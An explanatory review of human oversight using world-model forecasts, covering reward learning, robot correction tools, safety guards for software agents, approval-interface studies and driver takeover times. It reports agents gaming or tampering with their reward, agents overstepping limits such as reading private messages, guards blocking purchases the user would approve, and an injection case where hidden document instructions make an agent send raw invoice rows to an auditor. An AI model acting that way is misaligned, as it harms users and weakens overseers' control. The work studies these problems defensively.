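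1. A world model trains on recordings of the environment.
2. A program uses the world model to create imagined rollouts that are worth asking about.
3. A person labels each step of these rollouts as good, unsafe or neutral, and several copies of the reward model train on the labels.
4. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts to act, using model predictive control to choose actions with a high predicted reward.

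The program looks for four kinds of rollout. Those with a very high predicted reward expose reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the person wants. Those with a very low predicted reward supply examples of danger, which ordinary recordings rarely contain. The other two kinds are rollouts on which the copies of the reward model disagree and rollouts unlike any the person has labelled. To find each one, the program maximises:

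J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here τ is an imagined rollout, J(τ) measures how well it fits the kind of rollout the program is searching for, and p(τ) is the probability the world model assigns to it. Scenes can be strange but informative when λ is small, and they become more realistic as λ grows.

A person still has to choose the reward for each label. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues gave good states a reward of 1 and unsafe states a reward of −10. If every state is either good or unsafe, a state's predicted reward is positive only when the model gives it at least a 91% probability of being good. In a car racing game, they used 10 and −1 so that the car would not drive too cautiously, which lowered that threshold to about 9%.

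In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap but started near the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from labels on their real behaviour had never come across the trap, and they failed in 75% of test runs.

The task suited ReQueST unusually well. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion by hand, so the result did not depend on a learned forecast. Each query was a single imagined step that could put the agent anywhere on the map. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the person. When training and testing began in the same corner, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour.

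In the racing game, a world model learned from images recorded during random driving, which can take a car off the road. The danger therefore moved from training the agent to collecting the data. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe expert demonstrations instead.

### 160 hours of careful play

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people. Their agent sees a simulated arena from ground level and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

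Twenty contractors each spent eight hours moving around the arenas, 160 hours in all. Their task was to explore as widely as possible without falling, rather than to collect apples, because the world model needs examples from every part of the arena. They produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each.

Rating took another 10 hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve from −1 to 1 to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. Another 200 were split equally between behaviour with very high and very low predicted reward.

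The curves mattered because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. With simple labels, as in the 2019 version, the reward model had almost no good examples to learn from, and the agent ate barely one apple per run. A curve also rewards the agent for moving in the right direction.

Once the ratings were complete, the agent planned by comparing 128 random sequences of 100 steps. In each sequence, it turned for a while and then walked forward. It carried out the first 50 steps of the best sequence before planning again. At the arena's speed, 100 steps last less than two seconds, but planning was so slow that a 15-second run took about 15 minutes, even with the work spread over 50 machines.

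ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent fell at least 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. ReQueST's agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent acting at random ate one.

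This count leaves out some of the development work. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the actual arena, because errors on held-out ratings were a poor guide to the agents' performance. They acknowledge that a developer could not do this in a real-world task, where testing a bad agent could cause the kind of accident that ReQueST is meant to prevent.

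A second version of the arena let the agent tamper with its reward. The distance between two red blocks determined a standard agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's ratings rather than the blocks. This protection depends on people recognising tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that people may miss subtler kinds in future systems.

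### When the imagined future looks too good

A person who rates an imagined video can judge only what the world model renders. In the arena, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts could degrade into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to give a neutral rating of 0 whenever a clip was too blurred to understand. This rule is sensible for apples but risky for hazards, because a badly rendered hazard gets the same rating as empty floor.

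A world model trained only on safe play may also be unable to simulate an accident accurately. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recording with a fall or a touched block, then repeating the process with new ratings. The agent was about as safe as before, probably because contractors gave it low ratings near the edge, before any fall, so the world model only had to simulate the approach correctly.

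Some accidents happen without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. A developer could record people dropping plastic cups and hope that the training carries over to porcelain ones.

Much newer world models still have trouble with failures of this kind. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used released world models to predict the results of robot actions that had failed when carried out. In one set of 484 failures, a model given extra training on its original data rated 80% as likely successes. On a real arm, 90% of the predicted images for failed actions looked more like success than failure. A person watching such a forecast would approve an action that was going to fail.

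Their repair starts from successful demonstrations and alters the actions, such as by loosening the grip or letting go too early. The robot or a simulator carries out the altered actions, and the world model trains on the results. This cut the 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs, and the 90% to 33%. In one of the four runs, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. The repair also needs real or simulated failures, so a developer may have to let the robot break some inexpensive cups to get trustworthy forecasts of breakage.

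World models can nevertheless be good enough for a person to do more than rate them. *Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues) runs a robot policy inside a world model and lets a person take over when the imagined rollout starts to go wrong. The person can then return to the same moment and record a different correction, which on a real robot would require setting up the scene again. Across three real tasks, training on these corrections raised the policy's success rate by an average of 37.9 percentage points, 19 points more than a comparison method that also ran the policy inside the world model. Success inside the world model also correlated strongly with success on the real robot (0.953).

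### Following a robot that is not there

In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use real surroundings instead of imagined ones. They attach an iPhone to a handheld gripper that has the same shape as the robot's and costs about $70 to make. The user walks up to a table with real objects on it and plays the part of the robot.

1. The phone sends its camera image to a server. The server runs the policy and returns the next 16 planned actions in less than 150 milliseconds.
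2. The screen shows the planned positions of the gripper as a row of virtual coins in the room. The tilt of each coin shows how the gripper would turn.
3. The user moves the handheld gripper along the coins. At the end of the row, the phone requests a new plan, and the user can also press a button to request one at any time.
4. If the coins lead to the wrong place, the user records the correct movement from there.
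5. The phone uploads the recording, and the policy trains on it immediately. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the original demonstrations, so that the policy does not forget what it could already do.
6. After every 100 training steps, the server receives the updated policy. Within minutes, the user can see whether the coins have moved to a better place.

The driving overseer in PPL has about a second to read each predicted path, but here nothing moves until the user moves. The forecast also comes from the policy itself, so it doesn't assume, as PPL does, that the agent will repeat one action. The preview is still not exact, because a robot carries out only the first 8 of the 16 actions before it plans again and might never make the movements shown in the far half of the row.

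The phone also checks each recording as it is made and warns the user if the phone loses track of its position or the robot's joints could not reproduce the movement. In a room with few visual landmarks, these checks reduced the share of unusable recordings from 30% to zero, with 50 recordings in each condition.

### How corrections by phone compare with corrections on a robot

Fang and colleagues compared RoboPocket with DAgger on a task in which a real robot arm sorts three coloured blocks into boxes in a fixed order. Each method started with 100 demonstrations and added 50 corrections, and each final policy ran for 20 trials. RoboPocket's policy scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for DAgger when its policy kept learning between corrections and 0.80 when it did not.

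The gap between 0.91 and 0.88 is about two of the 60 blocks in 20 trials, too little to show that either method trains better policies. The more useful result is that RoboPocket cut the average time per correction from 91.5 seconds on the robot to 55.7 seconds, so 50 corrections took about 46 minutes instead of 76.

The button for requesting a new plan also saved time. In a separate test on the same task, some users started from random positions and followed the coins until the policy succeeded or went wrong. Others explored freely and used the button to look for places where the plan was bad. An effective correction took 75.7 seconds for those who followed the coins and 39.1 seconds for those who explored. The resulting policies scored about the same, at 5.25 and 5.30.

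If those scores are out of the task's usual 9 points, they equal only about 0.58 on the scale on which RoboPocket scored 0.91. Both tests used 100 demonstrations and 50 corrections, and Fang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The times and scores can therefore be compared only within each test.

Seeing the current plan may also help people avoid harmful corrections. In towel folding, an expert watched videos of the robot failing and then recorded corrections, which lowered the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.50. Corrections made with RoboPocket raised the score to 0.88. Across four tasks, including towel folding, pouring seasoning and putting snacks in a bag, policies corrected with RoboPocket matched or beat policies trained on up to twice as much ordinary demonstration data.

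Because no robot has to be present, several people can teach the same policy in different places. Four users did this in four rooms, each giving 12 corrections. To test how much the variety of rooms mattered, Fang and colleagues also collected corrections in just one room (room 4) and tested the policy in every room.

| Corrections added | Score in room 4 | Average score in the other rooms |
|---|---|---|
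| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12, all from room 4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48, all from room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 48, 12 from each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement in room 4 came from the first 12 corrections, which would take one person about 11 minutes at the speed of the earlier test. After that, corrections from elsewhere helped more in the other rooms. The last row does not show how the policy would perform in a new room, because the corrections came from all four rooms.

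### Can people spot the bad plans?

RoboPocket works only if users notice when the coins lead somewhere wrong. The paper's appendix describes a study of ten volunteers with varying experience of teaching robots. After a ten-minute warm-up, each recorded five corrections with a fixed policy and five with one that kept learning, in random order. All ten said the coins helped them find the policy's failures, and seven called them "very helpful".

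These are opinions, and Fang and colleagues did not check how many bad plans the volunteers missed. They did find that the volunteers' recordings covered a similar range of situations to those of experienced experimenters. They did not compare policies trained on the two sets of recordings, a comparison they say is still needed. A more direct test would be to put a robot in the same starting positions afterwards and count how many of its failures the volunteers had predicted.

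Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-UMI*, give the job of spotting bad plans to software. The person simply performs the task with a handheld gripper, without looking at a forecast. Meanwhile, the policy receives the same camera images and makes ten predictions of the next movement. When the person's movement is complete, the program compares it with the predictions:

score = (average distance from the predictions to the person's movement) − ½ × (average distance between the predictions)

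The distance combines position, rotation and gripper opening. A score above 1.2 triggers a request for help, and the person records a demonstration from that point to the end of the current part of the task.

Suppose the ten predictions are on average 1.5 units from the person's movement. If all ten are identical, the score is 1.5 and the program asks for a demonstration. If they differ from one another by 0.8 on average, the score is 1.1 and the program does not ask for one. The score is therefore highest when the policy confidently predicts a movement the person did not make. Such a prediction isn't necessarily a mistake, because the policy may do the task in a different way.

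Han and colleagues compared HIL-UMI with HG-DAgger on a real robot in a task that involves opening drawers and putting away pens and toys. HIL-UMI needed 73 milliseconds of a person's time for each recorded frame, and HG-DAgger needed 413. For the 12,000 frames in one round of training, that is about 15 minutes instead of 83. HIL-UMI's final policy also scored about five points more out of 100, equal to half a toy per run. With only 10 trials per policy, this lead could be due to chance. HIL-UMI also trains its policy to favour actions that advance the task, so even a real lead would not show that its way of choosing corrections was better.

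### What a drawn path leaves out

The coins show where the gripper will go but not how hard it will press. They may lead to a jar of seasoning, close around it and rise as they should, but the robot can still drop the jar if its grip is too weak. Fang and colleagues therefore warn that the coins cannot reliably reveal failures that depend on force, friction or how much an object gives way. A user following the coins may even hide the problem by squeezing harder without noticing.

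Other groups have begun to add the missing sense of touch. *RUMI* (2026) describes a similar handheld gripper and a device that lets people feel and control the gripper's force when they operate a real or simulated robot remotely. The device helps a person demonstrate the right force, but does not show them a policy's planned force. *Physical Canvas* (2026) presents a world model that predicts touch as well as images. Developers can run a policy inside it without a robot, though another network, not a person, scores the results. A forecast that coloured each coin by its predicted pressure would combine these ideas.

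A human hand also reaches different states from a robot. A user who follows the coins steers smoothly and makes small adjustments. A robot might overshoot, nudge a block out of place and then have to deal with it. Fang and colleagues reduce one difference by giving the policy a single image at a time, which doesn't show how fast the hand was moving. But they acknowledge that RoboPocket does not inherit DAgger's guarantee, which holds for states that the agent itself reaches.

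HIL-UMI probably makes this gap wider. RoboPocket's user follows the policy's plan at least part of the way towards a mistake, whereas HIL-UMI's user always does the task properly. HIL-UMI's policy therefore learns what to do at the point where it would have gone wrong, but its training data has few examples of what comes after a mistake. Behavioural cloning has a similar weakness, although HIL-UMI's requests for extra demonstrations concentrate the data where the policy is weak.

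The direct remedy is to use the real robot again. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot works at a real task while a person watches and takes over through a virtual reality controller when necessary. The system, TIDE, retrains the policy as the robot works and loads the updated version between attempts. The contact forces, displaced objects and policy mistakes are then all real.

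TIDE learns from the robot's actions as well as the person's. It cuts each successful attempt into sequences of 50 actions and labels each sequence as human or robot, leaving out any that mix the two. The policy trains on both kinds along with their labels. After training, the program always gives it the "human" label so that it acts more like the person. In a task of fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the policy achieved 80% of the possible progress over 20 unassisted trials. It achieved 65% when trained without the labels and 67.5% when trained on only the human sequences.

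In the 41 successful attempts at inserting the bit, the person controlled only 3.7% of the robot's steps, or about 48 seconds out of nearly 22 minutes. But they had to watch throughout, and this figure leaves out failed attempts, which TIDE discards. Each task took less than an hour from the first attempt to the final policy. A version that collected all the data before training performed about as well, so training during data collection mainly made the improvements available sooner.

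An hour of supervised mistakes does little harm if the robot might only drop a screwdriver bit. If it handles glass or works near people, a developer could first use RoboPocket to correct plans that are visibly wrong, then let the robot move under supervision to find the failures that appear only on contact. Testing this combination against TIDE alone on bit insertion, with the same amount of a person's time, would show how many of the robot's real mistakes can be prevented by correcting its plans on the phone first.

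## Software agents: predicting the consequences of an action before it runs

RoboPocket's user can spot a bad plan because the coins lead to the wrong place in the room. A software agent has no path through a room to show. Its language model reads the screen or the result of the last command, then clicks, types or calls a tool, such as a function that sends an email. A forecast for such an agent is usually a written description of what an action will change, or a list of numbers that only another program can read.

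Software has one advantage over cars and robots: the overseer usually has time to check an action before it runs. A car keeps moving while the overseer looks at the forecast, but a file stays where it is until the agent deletes it.

### A folder that a later step needs

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to free some disk space and then write the monthly sales report. The agent finds an 8 GB folder called "old exports" and proposes to delete it permanently. The folder contains last month's sales figures, which the report has to compare with this month's. This problem is easy to miss when the deletion is judged alone, because the folder belongs to the user and the user asked for more space.

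A short-term forecast would show only that the folder will disappear and 8 GB will become free. A longer-term one would also show that the report will lack last month's figures and that nobody can undo the deletion. A program could then block the action, the agent could read the warning and move the folder to another drive, or the user could decide.

Users often get much less information than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which spares people from answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

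### SafePred: written warnings for the agent

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, used a second language model as the world model. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives the proposed action, the task, the current plan, the rules, up to seven recent steps and a text description of the screen.
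4. It writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task.
5. It lists any rules the action would break and explains why. The action gets a risk score.
6. If the score is 0.7 or lower, the action runs. If it is higher, the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action.

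The long-term forecast has no fixed horizon. The world model predicts whether the action would help or block later steps and whether anyone could undo it. Chen and colleagues chose not to predict one screen after another, because errors would build up and an attacker could change the screen at any point.

In one test, the agent had to write a script and run it with an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, that the login would fail, and that a password stored this way could leak. The risk score was 0.8, so the action did not run. The agent then stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to type the real password. Another agent also received a score of 0.8 because it kept clicking the same bookmark button without making progress. The score therefore covers wasted effort as well as danger, which may help explain why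 SafePred's agents completed more tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, in which attackers plant instructions on web pages, hoping the agent will obey them. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks the current action against rules and gives feedback but makes no forecast.

| Test | Measure | No guard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
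| OS-Harm | Followed the safety rules | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm | Completed the task | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP | Followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP | Completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

Delayed harm is the main reason to make a forecast, but these tests provide little evidence about it. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. The agent already followed the rules in 41 of them without a guard, so SafePred could improve compliance in only three. They report a 35% success rate with SafePred on these tasks, the same figure as for all of OS-Harm, but their other results imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a guard. Most of SafePred's improvement came from tasks with immediate risks.

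The forecast also did little to help recognize unsafe actions. On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labelled 90.6% of individual steps correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard.

With the guard, the average OS-Harm task used about 248,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), compared with 133,000 without a guard. It also took about three times as long, roughly as long as with HarmonyGuard.

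### DreamGuard: a forecast in 25 milliseconds

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the written forecast with an encoded one to save time. In their tests, SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds per check, depending on the benchmark, while DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds.

1. A language model converts the instruction, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
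2. A small neural network combines these with a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts the encoded state after the action.
3. From the predicted state, the program estimates the chance that this action causes harm at once, and a second score for the chance that the run is heading towards harm.
4. It averages the second score over recent steps in two ways, then combines both averages with the immediate score.
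5. It returns BLOCK if the immediate score is too high, HOLD if the combined score is too high, and PASS otherwise. Both BLOCK and HOLD stop the action.

The program predicts only one state ahead, but Lin and colleagues trained the second score to reflect harm up to three steps ahead. Its training target is 1 for a harmful action and for the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for anything earlier.

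The combination rule lets several weak signs add up to a strong one. Leaving out the weights, it is:

combined score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a is the immediate score, and b and c are the two averages. Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds over several steps. On the rest of SafetyDrift, it stopped 96% of unsafe runs and 4% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it stopped 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones.

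On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's early interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. This is further ahead than its training labels reach, so some of the alarms must have come at steps with a target of 0. DreamGuard may have learned to recognise the kinds of task that go wrong in SafetyDrift, rather than to predict a particular harm. On another benchmark, ASSE-Security, it stepped in before the harmful action in only 35% of unsafe runs, compared with 96% on SafetyDrift. Early alarms are also hard to check, because the agent has not yet proposed anything harmful and the forecast is a list of numbers.

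The forecast reduced false alarms. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted one on ASSE-Security, their system stopped 25% of safe runs, up from 10%, while stopping nearly the same share of unsafe runs as before.

DreamGuard also ran alongside a working agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guard, the agent handled 9 of the unsafe cases safely and completed 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it handled 35 safely and completed 47. With SafePred, the figures were 20 and 35. With TS-Guard, which makes no forecast, they were 32 and 47, so the agent handled only three more unsafe cases safely with DreamGuard than with TS-Guard.

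### Advice or a veto

These tests compare whole systems, so they do not show whether the forecast or some other part made the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, kept the agent the same and changed how it could use the forecast. In one condition, the agent had no forecast. In the advisory condition, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the blocking condition, a program checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision.

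Four language models acted as agents in two environments. The first, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows such as filing reports and making bookings. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent oversteps limits on tools, files or information. Its completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advisory | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advisory | Completion: blocking |
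|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The other environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Here "safe success" is the percentage of runs in which the agent demonstrably completed the task and passed the safety checks, and "completion" is the same measure without the safety checks.

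| Agent | Safe success: no forecast | Safe success: advisory | Safe success: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advisory | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

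Blocking made all four agents safer in digital workflows, by 3 to 10 points, although two of them completed noticeably less. The main evidence against forecasts comes from the household tasks, where safe success rose for one agent and fell for three. Some of those changes are probably noise, because GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success was 5.5 points lower in the advisory household runs than with no forecast available, even though it never requested one. Only Gemini's gain of 12.6 points and GLM's loss of 7.1 are larger than that.

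Advice helped little in either environment. Agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital workflow runs and at most 16% of household runs. When they asked for advice in digital workflows, they changed their proposed action about nine times in ten, but at most 20% of cases went from unsafe to safe.

Blocking also increased token use. In digital workflows, the average task used 850,000 tokens, 6.3 times as many as without a forecast, because the program had to check each revised action again. Household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens as they did without a forecast.

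### Why a good forecast may not help

Zhao and colleagues next tested the forecasts separately, by giving seven prediction models the beginning of a recorded run and asking about the risk of a later action. The models had to look up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and up to three in household tasks. Several caught far fewer risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can hide this problem because most actions are safe. If 10 actions out of 100 are risky, a model that never warns is 90% accurate but catches none of the risky actions. The decline varied by model, and some models recovered when looking further ahead.

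Zhao and colleagues then deliberately spoiled the forecasts while leaving the blocking program in place. The table shows some results for Qwen3.5-27B in digital workflows.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

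Safety rose even when the explanation had nothing to do with the action. Four of the five ways of spoiling the forecast kept its verdict on whether the action was risky, so the program could still block the right actions. Unrelated text lowered completion by 10 points, presumably because the agent no longer learned what to do instead. Gemini, however, became both less safe and less successful when explanations were unrelated, damaged or missing.

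Reversing the verdict gave a high safety score for a different reason: an agent that completes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. With reversed verdicts, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

The last row of the table gives the most reason to doubt that better world models will solve the problem. Trying an action in a separate copy of the environment shows its actual immediate result, but this made Qwen no safer than an ordinary forecast did. A correct forecast of one action cannot prevent a violation several actions later if the agent forgets the warning or nobody checks for that kind of harm.

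A favourable forecast can also discourage further checks. One agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast showed no risk, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded an access violation. In a household run, the program stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The strip had no switch that the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the risk score was 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on, although a person could have moved the mug first.

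An agent may also fail to use something it has already read. *SEAM* (2026) paused agents just before they confirmed an action and asked them to answer SUBMIT or STOP. When the fact that made the action harmful was on the current page, agents answered STOP in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read the fact several steps earlier, it answered STOP in only 2% to 14%, and the question made almost no difference. In the folder example, a warning would therefore work best if it appeared with the deletion and repeated that the report needs last month's figures.

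### Who gets the warning

None of these forecasts goes to a person by default. SafePred sends its warning to the agent, and DreamGuard just stops the action. Lin and colleagues don't specify who, if anyone, reviews a HOLD. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), the agent sees predicted screen images for several possible actions and picks one. *VeriOS* (2025) describes an agent that asks the user for help, but in response to a current screen that looks untrustworthy rather than a forecast.

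A guard that stops an agent without asking the user can block an action the user would have approved. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for phone agents that predicts the next screen in words and ends the task if it classifies the action as unsafe. In one training example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and clicking the checkout button counts as unsafe because it would lead to an unauthorised payment. The user could authorise the payment by confirming the purchase.

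### Showing the consequences to the user

Designers have often suggested showing users what an action will do. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that almost all students were unhappy when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first, and recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, calls for clearer information about an action's consequences and whether it can be undone. Controlled tests of such previews are still scarce.

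The closest work is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

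The interface records where each file's contents came from and uses these records to predict the effect of the next action. The user sees the original instruction, the exact action and a sentence explaining that the file contains raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The interface forecasts only a single action, and it calculates the forecast from records rather than with a learned world model.

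Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each person used one of four interfaces.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
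| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fairest test of the consequence statement is against the full log, since both interfaces contained the same facts. The statement led to an estimated 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals than the full log did, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. It did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, since people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface.

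The statements in this experiment were always correct. Hossain and colleagues next want to test whether people notice when one is wrong. That matters because their monitor, tested separately, detected only 107 of 120 violations.

Clear wording may not be enough if people approve too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. People who reviewed each action approved 40% of the actions that overreached.

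Another group first set general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals were reasonable, because an unrequested action can still be useful. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But the results suggest that a prompt should show both what the action will do and whether the user asked for it.

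Asking the user about every action also takes too long. At 33 seconds per decision, a user would spend nearly 10 minutes approving Yan's 18 actions. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and send a person only the cases it cannot settle, with an explanation of what is missing. This design would be agent-gated, like the Sirius monitor, but the user would see why they were being asked.

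### Corrections that the agent does not learn from

The robot systems turn a person's takeover into training data, whereas SafePred and DreamGuard do not train the acting agent. SafePred's advice affects the current task but does not change the agent's policy, so the agent may repeat the same mistake in a later task. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller world model on about 1,600 predictions from larger language models, not on people's corrections. Users in the approval studies could stop an action, but the agent did not learn from their decisions.

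*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) is closer to the robot systems. Its method lets an agent work for several steps until it reaches the kinds of off-course states that expert demonstrations leave out, then trains on those states. This addresses the same gap as DAgger, but without a person responding to a forecast.

Approval screens could supply such data. If a user refuses to let the agent delete the folder and tells it to move the folder instead, the two actions form a preference pair. But the quality of the labels would be a problem. Even when told the consequence, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 29 harmful requests and 103 legitimate ones, so 22% of the actions labeled good would have been harmful. With the short description, the share would have been 38%. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, which would lower both figures, but people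 who seldom see one may also pay less attention.

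## Driver takeover studies: how much warning a person needs

The volunteers who approved or refused a software agent's actions could spend half a minute on each decision because the agent waited for them. In well over a hundred experiments, researchers have measured how quickly people take over from automated cars, which keep moving while the person reacts. The results give a rough idea of how far ahead a forecast has to reach.

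### Time to the first response

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time is the time from the warning (or from the hazard, if there is no warning) until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds under partial automation, where the driver has to keep watching the road, and 2.80 seconds at higher levels, where the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over.

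At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car covers 32 metres in 2.14 seconds, the average response time. PPL's driving forecast covers one second, or 15 metres. A driver who learned of an obstacle only from that forecast and responded in the average time would touch the controls 17 metres too late.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model of what changes the average. The first row of the table describes a driver who is looking at a fixed screen, doesn't have to watch the road, and hears an urgent warning with no other traffic to consider. Each later row changes one condition.

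| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.15 s | 32 m |
| Driver has to supervise the car | 1.62 s | 24 m |
| No screen or other visual task | 1.95 s | 29 m |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 39 m |
| Warning makes no sound | 2.66 s | 40 m |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 41 m |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s | 51 m |

Combining the model's coefficients gives an estimated takeover time of about 1.5 seconds for a supervising driver with no visual task, and about 3.3 seconds for one interrupted while using a handheld phone in traffic.

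These are averages, but crashes depend on the slowest responses. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was urgent. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and drivers who had been reading a newspaper took longer, with more variation, than those who had been watching the system. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

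### More warning makes people slower

People given a longer warning use some of the extra time before they act, so their safety margin grows by less than the time added. In experiments that compared short and long warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to respond to the long ones. Zhang and colleagues think drivers with time to spare first check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

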